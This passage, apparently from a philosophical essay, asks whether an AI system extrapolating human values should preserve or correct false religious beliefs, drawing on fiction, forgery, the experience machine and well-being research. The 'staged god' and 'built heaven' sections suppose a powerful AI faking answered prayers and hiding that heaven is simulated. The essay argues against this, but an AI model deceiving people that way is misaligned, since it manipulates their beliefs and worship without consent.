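- So a good extrapolation would keep religious practice too, even if its doctrines are false.

Few people would dispute that a good extrapolation of our values would keep art among them. More knowledge might change which novels we like, but learning that *Hamlet* is invented can't make us like it less, because we already know that it is.

### Crying over Anna Karenina

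It may seem obvious that art's worth doesn't depend on belief, but this idea leads to a puzzle that philosophers call the paradox of fiction. In *How Can We Be Moved by the Fate of Anna Karenina?* (Radford and Weston, 1975), Colin Radford imagines a man telling him a harrowing story about his sister. Once the man admits that he has no sister, we can't go on feeling sorry for her. So it seems that we have to believe in someone's suffering to pity them, yet we pity Anna Karenina even though we know she never existed.

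Radford rejects six solutions to the puzzle. He argues, for instance, that we remember we are watching a play, since we would try to stop Tybalt if we thought he was really about to kill Mercutio. Small children at a pantomime do sometimes try to get on stage and save Jack from the giant. He also argues that we weep for Anna herself, not only for the real women who have suffered as she did. Radford concludes that our feelings about fiction are natural but incoherent. He compares them to the little jump a tennis player gives to lift a ball that is already going into the net.

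Michael Weston replies that even if we must believe a factual report to pity someone in it, we may not need belief in every setting. People read reports to find out what happened, but someone watching *Romeo and Juliet* neither believes nor disbelieves it.

*Emotion in Fiction* traces the modern debate to Radford's paper and to Kendall Walton's "Fearing Fictions" (1978). Walton answers that audiences play a game of make-believe. His example is Charles, who shrieks when a green slime on a cinema screen comes towards him. Charles's heart pounds, but he has no urge to leave or call the police, so Walton denies that he is literally afraid. Walton compares him to a child who runs screaming from a father pretending to be a monster, then comes back for more. It is true within the game that Charles is afraid, just as it can be true within a game of mud pies that there is a pie in the oven.

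The argument from art doesn't depend on which of these philosophers is right, since they all accept that people respond strongly to stories they know are untrue. But if Radford is right that these responses are inconsistent, designers should be careful about removing inconsistency. A system that made us perfectly consistent would stop us weeping for Anna Karenina, and hardly anyone would want that. Likewise, a former believer who still feels grateful during evensong may be no more confused than a reader who weeps for her.

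### What an unbeliever hears in Bach

Sacred music is the best evidence that religion resembles art in this way, because many people with no faith already love it. In *Religious Music for Godless Ears*, Neill and Ridley (2010) note that many atheists rank Bach's B minor Mass among the greatest works of art. They worry that atheists' experience of the Mass must be compromised or incomplete, which would make their high opinion of it unwarranted. They reject several answers to this worry, but conclude that at least one sort of atheist can engage with such music in a way that justifies calling it great. This gives the argument from art only limited support, because it leaves open how many unbelievers can do so.

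An unbeliever can appreciate much of Bach's *St Matthew Passion*. He knows what mobs are like, so he can feel the cruelty of the chorus that calls for Jesus's crucifixion. He has probably let a friend down, so he can feel Peter's shame after denying that he knew Jesus. Other passages are harder for him. When Jesus says that one of the disciples will betray him, they ask "Lord, is it I?", and the choir responds with a hymn that begins "It is I". A Lutheran in Bach's congregation would have taken the hymn to be about her own sins and a man who had really died for them. The unbeliever can imagine being her, or think about guilt in general.

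A believer writing in Commonweal feels the weight of sin more strongly in the crucifixion chorus than after the fiercest sermon, and experiences the chorales as resting in God. An atheist may find the chorales just as peaceful, but he won't think he is resting in God.

*Experiencing Christian art* (Efird and Gustafsson, 2015) argues that a secular person can't experience Christian art as a Christian can. According to the paper, coming to faith means coming to know what it is like to be loved by God, and Christian art is an opportunity to experience him. But if there is no God, the Christian isn't experiencing him either. She may still feel loved in a way the secular person doesn't, and that feeling may be much of what she values in the art, but it would depend on a false belief.

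RE:ONLINE's *Would a non-religious person experience a work of Christian art* objects that a lapsed Catholic might respond to an icon differently from someone raised as an atheist. A system that corrected religious beliefs would produce lapsed believers, so the pleasure that lifelong atheists take in Bach is a poor guide to how those people would feel. Some might love the music as much as ever, and others might find it too painful to listen to.

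### Richards and Eliot

In the 1920s, the critics I. A. Richards and T. S. Eliot disagreed about whether readers have to share a poem's beliefs. Richards thought poems don't really assert anything. The Inquiring Reader (2020) quotes a passage in which he suggests that all poetry contains an unstated "if": if things were like this, we would respond like that. He thought that where a belief is at all questionable, the response is better when it is free of any assertion. In *Practical Criticism* (1929), he argued that someone who asks whether a poem is true has, for the moment, stopped reading poetry and become an astronomer or a theologian.

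According to *Educating the Planet* in the London Review of Books, Richards praised Eliot's *The Waste Land* for "a complete severance between his poetry and all belief", and Eliot mildly objected to the description. Eliot, who joined the Church of England in 1927, agreed with Richards up to a point. *Poetry and Belief* quotes his advice that readers shouldn't skip Dante's theology but are "not called upon to believe" it, because philosophical belief differs from "poetic assent". But *Is it always my fault?* (Donoghue, 2007) also quotes him as saying that what Dante believed "is always relevant". In a note to the same essay on Dante, he conceded that readers probably get more pleasure from a poem if they share the poet's beliefs.

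The Spectator's *Mr. Eliot on Dante* quotes Thomas Carlyle's claim that we can enjoy imagination only so far as we believe it. Atheists who love Bach are good evidence against that claim, but are compatible with Eliot's much more modest view that belief adds something.

Eliot did not think religion was like poetry in this respect. He wrote in 1927 that poetry "is not a substitute for philosophy or theology or religion". So he could consistently hold that readers of Dante needn't believe in purgatory but that people who say the creed in church should believe it. The argument from art applies to the creed only if there is a separate reason to think that worship is like reading.

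### Where the comparison fails

Readers of *Anna Karenina* know from the start that it is a novel. Samuel Johnson, in a remark that Radford quotes, thought our pleasure in tragedy depended on knowing this: "if we thought murders and treasons real, they would please no more". A believer who learns that Mary isn't listening is more like someone who has wept over a false news report. Radford says that such a person would feel duped. It may be no comfort to her that the story is beautiful, because she never agreed to hear a story. (If Van Leeuwen is right that many believers' attitude is already close to make-believe, fewer of them would feel this way.)

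People can enjoy as fiction what others once believed. The ancient Greeks sacrificed to Zeus and Athena, and we still enjoy Homer. But mainly the stories, plays and sculpture have lasted, while the public sacrifices stopped long ago. Christian emperors banned them, so we can't tell how long people who had simply stopped believing would have continued them. Still, the example is better evidence that religious art can survive without belief than that worship can.

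Some practices also work only if people mean them. An actor who says "I promise" on stage hasn't promised anything, and an actor who prays for rain isn't asking anyone for it. Someone without faith can go on singing hymns or lighting candles, but it is harder to see what would be left of confessing to God. When the writer Mary McCarthy called the Eucharist a symbol, and a pretty good one, the Catholic novelist Flannery O'Connor answered, "Well, if it's a symbol, to hell with it." As a novelist, O'Connor understood the value of made-up stories.

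Believers also act on their beliefs in ways that audiences don't act on fiction. Charles stays in his seat, but Jack, the Jehovah's Witness, refuses a transfusion. Fiction is fairly safe partly because the audience knows they can't do anything about the slime, so its safety isn't evidence that a false religion is safe for people who believe it.

Making sacred art may require belief even if enjoying it doesn't. Commonweal notes that Bach wrote in the margin of his Bible that God is present in devotional music. The English composer Herbert Howells is a counterexample. *The Unbelief, yet Half-Religion, of Herbert Howells (I)* (2021) quotes the conductor David Hill, who wondered how a "known atheist", or possibly an agnostic, could write such impassioned church music. The Conversation's *Classical music's divorce from God has been one of the great failures* considers the possibility that talented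 composers would have written equally compelling music if atheism had been dominant for the past thousand years.

But Howells wrote for churches founded by believers, in a tradition they had developed. So a composer can apparently do without much faith of his own, but this doesn't show that the tradition could have begun without any. If it couldn't have, concertgoers would have a reason to want other people to believe, but that wouldn't give a believer a reason to remain mistaken. An assistant that hid evidence from her so that her church might produce another Bach would be using her for other people's benefit.

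### The forged Vermeer

Preferences about art can depend on false beliefs. In 1937 a Rotterdam museum bought *The Supper at Emmaus*, a painting of the risen Jesus breaking bread, as a Vermeer. The art historian Abraham Bredius thought that no other Vermeer showed "such a profound understanding of the Bible story" (quoted in Bible Gallery). After the Second World War the forger Han van Meegeren confessed to painting it. *The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork* (Jarrett, 2012) recounts that its value plummeted, though the picture looked the same. So even if people can value a painting without believing that the scene it shows took place, how much they value it can depend on who they believe painted it.

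*Art and authenticity* (Newman and Bloom, 2012) reports five experiments on why people value originals more than duplicates. In one that Jarrett describes, 180 people estimated the value of two paintings of the same covered bridge. Those who read that two artists had painted the same scene by coincidence tended to give the paintings similar values, while those who read that one artist had copied the other valued the original especially high and the copy especially low.

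In another experiment, 256 people read about someone making either a bronze sculpture or a piece of furniture. They valued the sculpture much more if the artist had worked on it with his own hands than if he had used machinery, but the difference was far smaller for furniture. Newman's *The duality of art* (2013) connects this result with "contagion", the belief that people pass on a special essence to things they touch. The same belief would explain why people don't want to wear a sweater that Hitler touched.

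People in these experiments judged what imaginary objects should be worth, and someone might give a copy a low price only because she expects buyers to pay little for it. Liao, Meskin and Fletcher (2020), in *The Vanity of Small Differences*, therefore asked about artistic quality. They surveyed 286 visitors to an exhibition of Grayson Perry's tapestries and 199 people online. In both groups, people who more strongly agreed that the tapestries contained Perry's essence rated them more highly, although he had designed them on a computer and machines in Belgium had woven them. But the researchers' attempt to change how people thought about the tapestries' origin mostly failed, so the result is only a correlation, and people may agree that a work contains the artist's essence because they already like it.

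An assistant could treat the two beliefs differently. Who painted a picture is a matter of fact that a buyer would normally want to know. The idea that an artist's essence remains in a bronze sounds like magic, but removing that belief might not remove the preference. Liao and colleagues cite the philosopher Carolyn Korsmeyer, who defends our concern for authentic things. A man who keeps his dead father's watch needn't be mistaken about anything. Adler (2023) argues that the art market's idea of authenticity is "a mutually agreed upon fiction". A value that comes from agreement can survive even if everyone knows where it comes from, as the value of banknotes does.

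Much of religion is more like the Vermeer than like *Anna Karenina*. Catholics venerate a relic because they think it belonged to a saint, and many believers treasure their scriptures because they think God inspired them. Pilgrims could agree to treat the water at Lourdes as special whatever happened there in 1858, but their agreement could not make it true that Mary appeared in the grotto.

People may also find new reasons to value something after learning the truth about it. Museum Boijmans Van Beuningen's *The Supper at Emmaus* describes the painting as the most famous forgery in Dutch art history, and the museum calls it one of its audience's favourites in a reply to a visitor. If an assistant in 1937 had valued the painting by subtracting whatever Vermeer's name added, it would have missed this later interest.

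### What the argument supports keeping

The argument from art is a good reason for a system to preserve religious music, buildings, stories and ceremonies. Unbelievers already value many of them, and people not yet born may too. A singing tradition is also hard to revive once nobody remembers how it sounded. The argument also applies to any practice that people would want to continue without the doctrine, as some secular congregations do.

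The argument from art also counts against replacing a practice with something that has similar effects. Pacific Standard's *Why Original Artworks Move Us More Than Reproductions* reports research by Newman, Daniel Bartels and Rosanna Smith suggesting that people think an original artwork has an essence that nobody can duplicate, but don't think this about tools. People may feel the same way about a service they have attended since childhood. If an assistant helps a lapsed Catholic find a secular choir, it shouldn't assume that she no longer misses Mass.

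The reason to preserve belief is weaker. Belief may deepen what people hear in a Passion and help a tradition produce new work. These benefits are a reason not to go looking for beliefs to correct, but they don't justify deceiving anyone. If the owner of a supposed Vermeer asks whether it is genuine, an assistant should tell him what it knows, but it can wait if he is only enjoying the picture.

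## Does a meaningful life need true beliefs?

A man who spends every evening enjoying a painting he wrongly believes is a Vermeer may be no worse off for his mistake, since the evenings feel just as they would if Vermeer had painted it. Suppose a woman prays to Mary every day for eighty years, feels loved throughout and dies content. If nobody was listening, did her life go less well for her than she thought? An AI system designed to promote people's well-being has to determine whether to protect contentment like hers.

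### The experience machine

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagines scientists who could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank. He asks whether you should plug in for life. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes his 1989 version, in which friendly beings from another galaxy offer machines to everyone. You would forget having plugged in, so the knowledge couldn't spoil your pleasure, and nobody outside would need your help.

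Nozick expected people to refuse to plug into the experience machine. He thought that we want to do things, not only feel as if we were doing them. He also thought that we want to be a certain kind of person, and that someone floating in a tank isn't any particular kind of person. Finally, he argued that a machine can simulate contact with a deeper reality but can't provide it, and he gave traditional religious views as an example of an outlook that values such contact. If people are right to refuse, hedonism is false, because hedonism holds that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it.

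Shelly Kagan's *Me and My Life* (1994) gives a more realistic example. A businessman is happy because his family love him and his colleagues respect him. In a second version, he has the same experiences, but everyone is deceiving him for their own gain. The second life seems worse, though it contains as much pleasure. Kagan wondered whether the deception makes the man himself worse off or only his life, since it changes nothing inside him.

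According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think that morality distorts our reactions to comparisons like this, because only a life in touch with reality contributes something to the world. This explanation is plausible for someone in a tank, but less so for the businessman, whose company may be just as useful to its customers in both lives.

Unlike the businessman, the woman who prays to Mary wasn't betrayed. Her priest believed what he taught her, and her friends and children loved her. But the businessman's example still counts against calling her life as good as it felt, because a love she relied on every day wasn't there.

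### Asking people to leave the machine

People might refuse the machine just because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) describes an experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and could swap it for the other. Only about 10% swapped, though roughly half must have got the one they liked less.

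The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested for this bias in 2010 by reversing Nozick's question. He asked 72 American students to imagine that they had been in a machine all along and could now leave. One group read that in reality they were in a maximum-security prison, another that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and a third read nothing about their real lives.

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, asked one group of students Nozick's original question. He asked another group to advise Boris, a stranger who has spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his best experiences there. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Weijers (2018) reports in *Experience Machine Experiments*, a set of slides for a conference talk, that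 he offered Americans a machine far more enjoyable than ordinary life. Some also read that their family and friends had all plugged into machines of their own.

| Study | Choice | People | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers (2013) | Enter Nozick's machine | 79 | 84% |
| De Brigard | Leave the machine for prison | 24 | 13% |
| De Brigard | Leave it for Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| De Brigard | Leave it for an undescribed life | 24 | 54% |
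| Weijers (2013) | Advise Boris, happier in the machine | 77 | 45.5% |
| Rowland | Advise Boris, equally happy either way | 81 | 90% |
| Weijers (2018) | Enter a very enjoyable machine | 140 | 58% |
| Weijers (2018) | The same, with family and friends already in machines | 101 | 32% |

De Brigard's prison result is weak evidence about the value of reality, because someone can care about living in the real world and still not want to spend his life in a cell. The Monaco result is more surprising, but with 24 people the true figure could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Rowland also objects that De Brigard hasn't removed status quo bias, because the machine is the status quo in his stories.

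Boris avoids this problem, since he has lived half his life in each place. People divide almost equally over what he should choose when the machine would make him happier, but nearly everyone tells him to choose reality when it wouldn't. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises Rowland for not letting people answer that the two lives are equally good. But Rowland asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said that it made no difference. The Encyclopedia's better criticism is that anyone who thinks reality might matter has a reason to choose it when the machine offers no extra happiness, so Rowland's result can't show how much people value reality. Together, the two versions suggest that most people give reality some weight and that many would give it up for enough pleasure.

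People seem to value reality largely for the other people in it. In Weijers's last group, 68% accepted a machine with improved copies of their friends and family once the real ones were out of reach. This could support giving believers a substitute for God, who is also out of reach if he doesn't exist. But the machine also offered freedom from illness and disability, so people may not have accepted it for the copies. A believer might also object much more strongly to a copy of God than to a copy of her brother.

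Weijers also found that people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose the experience machine for a stranger than for themselves. He thinks people are more rational when they are detached from the choice. But detachment may just as well make them care less about the stranger's ideals, which matters here because the designers of an AI system would also be choosing for strangers.

Philosophers don't seem much better at these questions than anyone else. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a study by Guido Löhr in which 46% of the philosophers who chose reality, and 39% of the laypeople, showed signs of having misimagined the story. For example, some philosophers said they couldn't leave their families, though the question was only about their own good. None of the choices in the table was about religion. The answers are evidence that people care about more than how their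 lives feel, but they aren't evidence of how much a believer would give up to avoid being wrong about God.

### How well off is a contented believer?

Hedonists would say that the woman's eighty years of prayer were as good for her as they felt. They would say the opposite about a man who spent his life terrified of a hell that doesn't exist. So hedonism would have an AI system correct frightening falsehoods and leave comforting ones alone, provided that the comfort didn't lead to greater pain later. (Whether religion on balance makes people happier is a question for surveys.)

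Her life looks worse under desire theories. If she wanted to please God and there is no God, nothing she did satisfied that desire, however sure she was that it had. She did get many other things she wanted, such as a marriage in church and children who shared her faith. And if she wanted to please God only on condition that he existed, the desire may count as cancelled rather than frustrated. But if she most wanted to be close to Mary, and wanted it unconditionally, her strongest desire went unsatisfied for eighty years.

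Philosophers usually think that desire theories escape Nozick's objection, because most people want a real life and wouldn't get one in the machine. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, questions this view. One difficulty is that desire theories imply the machine would be good for the minority who want to plug in. Likewise, a believer who wanted only to feel loved would have everything she wanted, whether or not anyone loved her.

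Fred Feldman sets out a compromise in *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004). He understands pleasure as an attitude, that of being pleased that something is so, and considers a version of hedonism that gives such pleasure more value when the thing really is so. Suppose that a pilgrim's hour at the grotto contains 30 units of pleasure that Mary is near and 10 units of pleasure in the singing, and that pleasure in a falsehood counts for a tenth of its amount. The hour is then worth

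0.1 × 30 + 10 = 13

and not 40. This discounts only the pleasures that depend on the mistake. But it doesn't follow that someone should correct her. If she stopped believing and still enjoyed the singing, the hour would be worth 10, so she would be slightly worse off until she found some true pleasure worth more than 3.

In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), Wayne Sumner lets the person herself decide how much a false belief detracts from her well-being. He thinks a life goes well for someone if she is satisfied with it, and if that satisfaction is informed and her own. She doesn't have to know everything, because a false belief matters only if learning the truth would change her judgment of her life. One widow who learned that her husband had been unfaithful for years might decide that her happy marriage was a sham, while another might still think they were good years. Sumner would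 accept either judgment. Two women could therefore say the same prayers for eighty years because of the same false belief, and it could reduce the well-being of only one.

Sumner's test is hard to apply to someone who never learns the truth. A system would have to predict what she would say if she did, and her answer might change over time. Someone who has just lost her faith may call her whole life a waste, but ten years later be glad she had the hymns and the friends. Under Sumner's theory, she is the judge, but it is unclear which verdict should count.

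Even if the false belief makes her life worse, telling her might not make it better. At ninety she has little time to want other things, and on a desire theory she would only learn that her desire had already been frustrated. A woman of twenty who is about to enter an enclosed convent could live the next sixty years differently, so the case for making sure she has heard the objections is far stronger, though she may still decide to enter.

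### Devotion to something unreal

A life can be meaningful without being very happy. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), Susan Wolf argues that meaning comes from loving something worthy of love and actively engaging with it. She discusses the philosopher Richard Taylor's suggestion that the gods, who condemned Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill forever, might also have given him a drug that made him love doing it. Wolf allows that this Sisyphus might be happy, but she doesn't think his life would be meaningful, because rolling the stone achieves nothing worthwhile.

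Much religious devotion passes Wolf's test even if there is no God. A nun who nurses the dying for forty years because she sees Christ in each of them would then be wrong about Christ, but her patients are real and need her care. A man who carves an altarpiece has practised a difficult craft and made something beautiful. Both devote themselves to something that is worthwhile even if their religious beliefs are false, whatever reasons they would give.

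It is harder to defend the life of a hermit who spends forty years alone praising God as meaningful. He develops real discipline and concentration, but Sisyphus developed real muscles, and they didn't make his life meaningful. A better defence is that the hermit tried to do something worthwhile and failed. If there were a perfectly good God, being close to him would be worth forty years, but getting a stone to the top of a hill wouldn't be, even if it stayed there.

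If rescuers dig for three days to reach miners behind a rockfall and then find that nobody was in the mine, few people would compare them to Sisyphus. They were brave and skilful, and they dug out of concern for other people. But they would certainly have wanted to know on the first morning that the mine was empty, and it would be strange to keep this from them so that they could go on being brave. The hermit's real devotion likewise gives us a reason to respect him, but it doesn't justify keeping him digging.

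### The staged god

Suppose billions of people long for a god, and a very powerful AI has good evidence that none exists. It can't give them God, but it could answer their prayers and let them think God had done it. For example, a father at a grotto prays to Mary to save his sick daughter. The AI finds a treatment, gets it to her doctors, and arranges for him to hear a gentle voice at the grotto on the night she recovers.

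A hedonist system would add the voice if it made the father happier and he was unlikely to find out. Feldman's version would probably allow it too, but would give most of the credit to his joy that his daughter is well, because she really is well. On a desire theory, the father has two wishes, that his daughter should live and that Mary should save her. The treatment satisfies the first, but the voice cannot satisfy the second, even if it convinces him. So the system should cure the girl and leave out the voice.

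For Sumner, the answer depends on how the father would react to the truth. He might not care who saved her, or he might be furious that a machine had put on a show for him at the worst time of his life. Wolf's account raises another difficulty, because the father now worships something real, a machine that deserves thanks for curing children but doesn't deserve worship.

Believers would call this machine an idol. Many Christians and Muslims think worshipping anything except God is among the gravest sins, and would rather have their prayers go unanswered than have a machine trick them into worshipping it. The trick would also harm people whose religion was true. Once people knew that an AI could stage answers to prayers, nobody could trust an answered prayer again, even if God had answered it.

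Telling the father in advance would make the voice pointless or turn it into theatre. He might enjoy that, as people enjoy a Passion play, but he wouldn't believe that Mary had spoken to him.

### The built heaven

The AI could build a heaven and tell people exactly what it was. People there would never get ill or die, and they would have magnificent music and as much time with their friends as they wanted. Many believers would probably want to live there, much as they now want good hospitals.

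Such a place need not resemble Nozick's tank. The essay *contact with reality* points out that being in a machine doesn't determine how much contact with reality someone has. If the other inhabitants are real people, the friendships are real too. De Brigard's *Reality Doesn’t Matter* (2025) observes that people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. But Second Life's users know it is virtual, and they meet other people there, so their example supports a heaven whose inhabitants know it is virtual much better than one where this is kept secret.

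How the inhabitants would spend their time also matters. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study at a Chinese university in which Kelly Inglis asked about a future where a machine gave every sentient being constant pure pleasure, with no virtual world. Only 5.3% of respondents thought it a good future to aim for. A hedonist might still build the machine, but Wolf would want the inhabitants to have something worth doing, and most of them would presumably agree.

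A simulated heaven would lack only God. David Chalmers argues that if we are living in a simulation, most of our ordinary beliefs are still true, so perhaps the trees in a simulated heaven would be real trees of a sort. But his argument can't show that a simulated God would be real, because believers think that God made everything else and that nobody made him. An assistant could play the part of God, but a woman who knew this would still not meet the God she had hoped to meet.

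If the AI didn't tell her, she might wake there after what she took to be her death, hear a voice welcome her, and be perfectly happy. Hedonists would call this a complete success. On a desire theory, her deepest wish would never be satisfied. Feldman would discount her joy, and Sumner would ask whether she would still be satisfied if she knew.

Most believers presumably want their religion to be true and not merely to feel true, just as Harsanyi thinks people want real love and not an illusion of it. Paul told the Corinthians that if Christ had not been raised, their faith was futile. The Catholic Church has recognised only about one in a hundred of the cures reported at Lourdes, and it would have had no reason to be so strict if it cared only about how pilgrims felt.

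This counts against deceiving believers, and against leaving them deceived when they ask. It is a weaker reason for volunteering the truth, because wanting something to be true is different from wanting to find out whether it is. A man can want to be healthy and still put off a blood test. The same point also counts against treating a substitute as a success. If everyone in the built heaven believed they were with God, a system that reported having given them what they wanted would be measuring whether they believed their wish had come true, not whether it had.

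Someone might ask to be deceived. As in Nozick's later version, she could learn what the place was, choose to enter, and have the system erase her memory of the choice. Her consent makes this much better than tricking her, but she could never reconsider afterwards. The psychologist Joshua Greene imagines a company that interrupts its clients' simulated lives every ten years to ask whether they want to continue. A built heaven could do the same, although De Brigard's results suggest that many people would go back in mainly because they were used to it.

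## What studies of religion and well-being show

Surveys find that religious people are, on average, slightly happier than others. This could be due to their beliefs or to the life that goes with them. A woman who has prayed to Mary for eighty years, for example, usually also has a parish, with friends, a weekly routine and singing. An AI system needs evidence about whether the belief or that way of life makes people happier before it uses the surveys as a reason to leave a false belief alone.

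### How large the difference is

In *A many-analysts approach to the relation between religiosity and well-being*, Hoogeveen and colleagues (2022) gave the same data to 120 teams of researchers so that no one team's choices would determine the answer. The data covered 10,535 people in 24 countries, who had answered nine questions about their religion and 18 about their health, mood and relationships. Each team had to commit to its method before seeing the real data.

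Hoogeveen and colleagues could express 99 of the teams' results on a common scale, and all 99 were positive. The median was 0.12, so someone one standard deviation more religious than average would tend to be 0.12 standard deviations above average in well-being. A simple correlation of that size accounts for 0.12², or about 1.4%, of the differences in well-being between people. Two of the other teams used machine learning and found that religion contributed little to predicting well-being. One analyst found that social and economic status predicted it far better.

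The teams' agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on one statistical method, but they all used the same data, so any faults in it could affect all their results. Many participants came from student groups, online panels and the researchers' own networks. More than half had no religion, and only 6% were Muslim.

*The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger and more representative sample of 202,898 people in 22 countries. Its index averages the answers to twelve questions, each scored from 0 to 10, about happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and money. People who never attended religious services scored 6.86 on average, compared with 7.42 for those who went weekly and 7.67 for those who went more often. The 0.81-point gap between those who never went and those who went most often is slightly larger than the 0.69-point gap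 between employees and people looking for work.

These averages are not adjusted for other differences between the groups. For example, older people and married people also score higher, and they may attend more. The index also includes the statement "I understand my purpose in life". A nun who is sure that God called her to the convent would presumably give herself a 10, whether or not her belief is true.

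On some measures, religious people do no better than others, or do worse. VanderWeele and colleagues report that people who attend services have more physical pain, and an analysis of the 24-country data found something similar. Churchgoing probably doesn't cause the pain. People in pain may go to church for help, as many go to Lourdes. Well-being can affect religion, just as religion can affect well-being.

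The size of the gap varies widely between countries. People who attend more than once a week score 2.33 points higher than those who never attend in Hong Kong, but only 0.15 higher in India, where the true difference could be zero. This doesn't fit the claim in *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs* that religion is good for health in very religious countries, such as India, and has no benefit or does harm in secular ones. That claim comes from the many-analysts project, where it was much less certain than the main result, because only 65% of teams found an influence of national norms that they could distinguish from zero. The two projects also measured different things. In Hong Kong, people who attend several times a week may be an unusually committed minority, whereas an Indian who rarely attends a service may still pray at home every day.

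Following the same people over time gives better evidence about causes. *Longitudinal Analyses in the Global Flourishing Study*, a preprint that uses the survey's first two annual waves, found that religious attendance was among the more prominent predictors of flourishing a year later, along with marriage, hope, social support and a sense of belonging, after adjustment for many other characteristics. Gallup, which collects the data, had warned that the first wave could show only associations. The second wave helps show which came first, but an unmeasured factor could still cause both attendance and contentment. People also drop out between waves, and *Cohort update* lists reliance on self-reports among the project's limitations. Researchers can now apply to use a third wave, according to Baylor University's *World's Largest Study of Human Flourishing Opens Its Data to the Public*.

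No later wave will supply the experiment that would settle the matter, because nobody can assign people at random to believe in God.

### Friends, singing and faith

The next best method is to compare people who share one part of religious life but not another. Lim and Putnam (2010) did this in *Religion, Social Networks, and Life Satisfaction*, using survey data from repeated interviews with the same Americans. They concluded that religious people are more satisfied with their lives because they attend services regularly and make friends in their congregations. After accounting for attendance and these friendships, they found little evidence that private or subjective aspects of religion made a further difference.

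That seems to show that the belief is unnecessary. But Lim and Putnam also found that friends in the congregation improved satisfaction only for people with a strong religious identity. Someone who sits among the same friends every Sunday but no longer thinks of herself as a Catholic might not get the same benefit. Some people who call themselves Catholics believe very little of the doctrine, but for most people religious identity and belief probably go together.

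*Religiousness Measured by the Four Basic Dimensions of Religiousness Scale*, a survey of Polish believers, points the same way. It separates believing from bonding (emotional ties to the sacred, as in prayer or ritual), behaving (following moral rules) and belonging to a group. Believing had no correlation with well-being, and the other three had only weak ones. The best statistical model explained just 4% of the differences in social well-being and less of the differences in other kinds. But everyone in the sample was a believer, so the survey can't show what would happen to people who stopped believing altogether.

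Secular congregations allow a more direct comparison. The Sunday Assembly began in London in 2013 and copies the form of a Protestant service but leaves out God. A typical meeting has pop songs with a live band, a reading, a talk, a few minutes of quiet reflection and a collection. Members also meet in small groups during the week to make things, taste beer or volunteer.

Two psychologists surveyed 92 of its members once a month for six months. Members who spent more time in the small groups later reported higher well-being. Ten extra hours a month was associated with a rise of 0.3 on a ten-point scale, enough to move someone from the 59th percentile of the sample to the 69th. Attending the Sunday service made no detectable difference, and neither did time spent in other clubs and organisations. Asked what made them feel part of the community, 34% of members mentioned chatting before or after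 the service, 20% helping to run it and 15% the singing.

This result fits Lim and Putnam's findings well, since friendships seem to matter more than sermons in both. But the sample was small, barely half the members completed all six surveys, and the effect appeared only among the 39 men. The members had also chosen a secular congregation, so they may be the people most likely to enjoy one. The results don't show that a devout woman who lost her faith would be as happy there as she had been at Mass.

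Other researchers asked people how close they felt to their congregation immediately before and after a service. Christian services and Sunday Assemblies increased this feeling by similar amounts, and both improved people's mood. This is good evidence that a gathering can bring people together without any doctrine, at least briefly. Over a lifetime, a church may still offer something that an assembly lacks. In *Do You Need Religion to Enjoy the Benefits of Church Services?*, Brown, van Mulukom and colleagues note that few studies have compared the two directly, and suggest that a coherent moral narrative could make a difference.

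Secular congregations may also be harder to keep going. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Sunday Assembly Timeline* reports that Sunday Assembly's monthly attendance fell from about 5,000 in 2016 to about 3,500 in 2018, and its chapters fell from 70 to about 40. Plenty of churches are losing members too, but many have lasted for centuries. People who believe that God wants them in church have a reason to attend even when the weather is bad or the talk is dull. So even if a member's well-being doesn't depend directly on her belief, her congregation's survival might depend on it.

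### People who have left

Researchers can't make people lose their faith, but the many people who lose it anyway provide the closest thing we have to a real test of extrapolation. Their later preferences show what some believers wanted after losing their faith.

In *Religious residue* (2021), Van Tongeren and colleagues compared currently religious, formerly religious and never religious people, using national samples from the United States, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Hong Kong. Those who had left religion tended to fall between the other two groups in how they thought, felt and behaved. Psychologists call these people "religious dones", as opposed to the "nones" who never had a religion, and call what they keep "religious residue".

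People who gave up their religion, for example, were more likely to keep volunteering than to stop. Emma Young, writing about the research for the British Psychological Society, points out that many people who were never religious volunteer too. Anyone might see volunteering as part of who they are, so the habit may persist for reasons unrelated to religion. Still, whatever first led people to volunteer, the habit usually survived the loss of their religion. This is some evidence against the view that people must believe in God to be moral and have good values, which 44% of Americans held in 2019, according to The Conversation's *Faith still shapes morals and values*.

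*No longer religious but still spending money religiously* (2022) reports three studies, with 2,214 participants, of how much people would pay for religious products. Currently religious people would pay the most, former believers less, and people who had never been religious the least. So the products kept some of their value for former believers. But former believers, like the never-religious, preferred secular products to religious ones. Their greater willingness to pay than the never-religious was partly explained by the rituals they still took part in and the time they spent with religious people. Some may therefore have been willing to pay for products they did not want for themselves, such as a rosary for a religious parent.

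In *Leaving My Religion*, Fenelon and Danielsen (2016) found in American survey data that people who had left a religion reported worse health and well-being than those who had stayed and those who had never had one. The difference disappeared when they controlled for church attendance. This suggests that leavers suffer mainly from losing the practice, and that someone who stopped believing but kept attending might lose little. Illness or unhappiness may also make people stop attending.

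*Who Benefits from Religious Attendance?* (2025), a set of slides estimating the effects of starting and stopping attendance, finds that people become less cooperative when they attend less, and that this loss is larger than the gain when they attend more. If that is right, an AI system that talked someone out of going to church probably wouldn't undo the harm by talking her back into it. The slides report no clear effect on people's sense of support or belonging, which is surprising if friendship is the main benefit of going.

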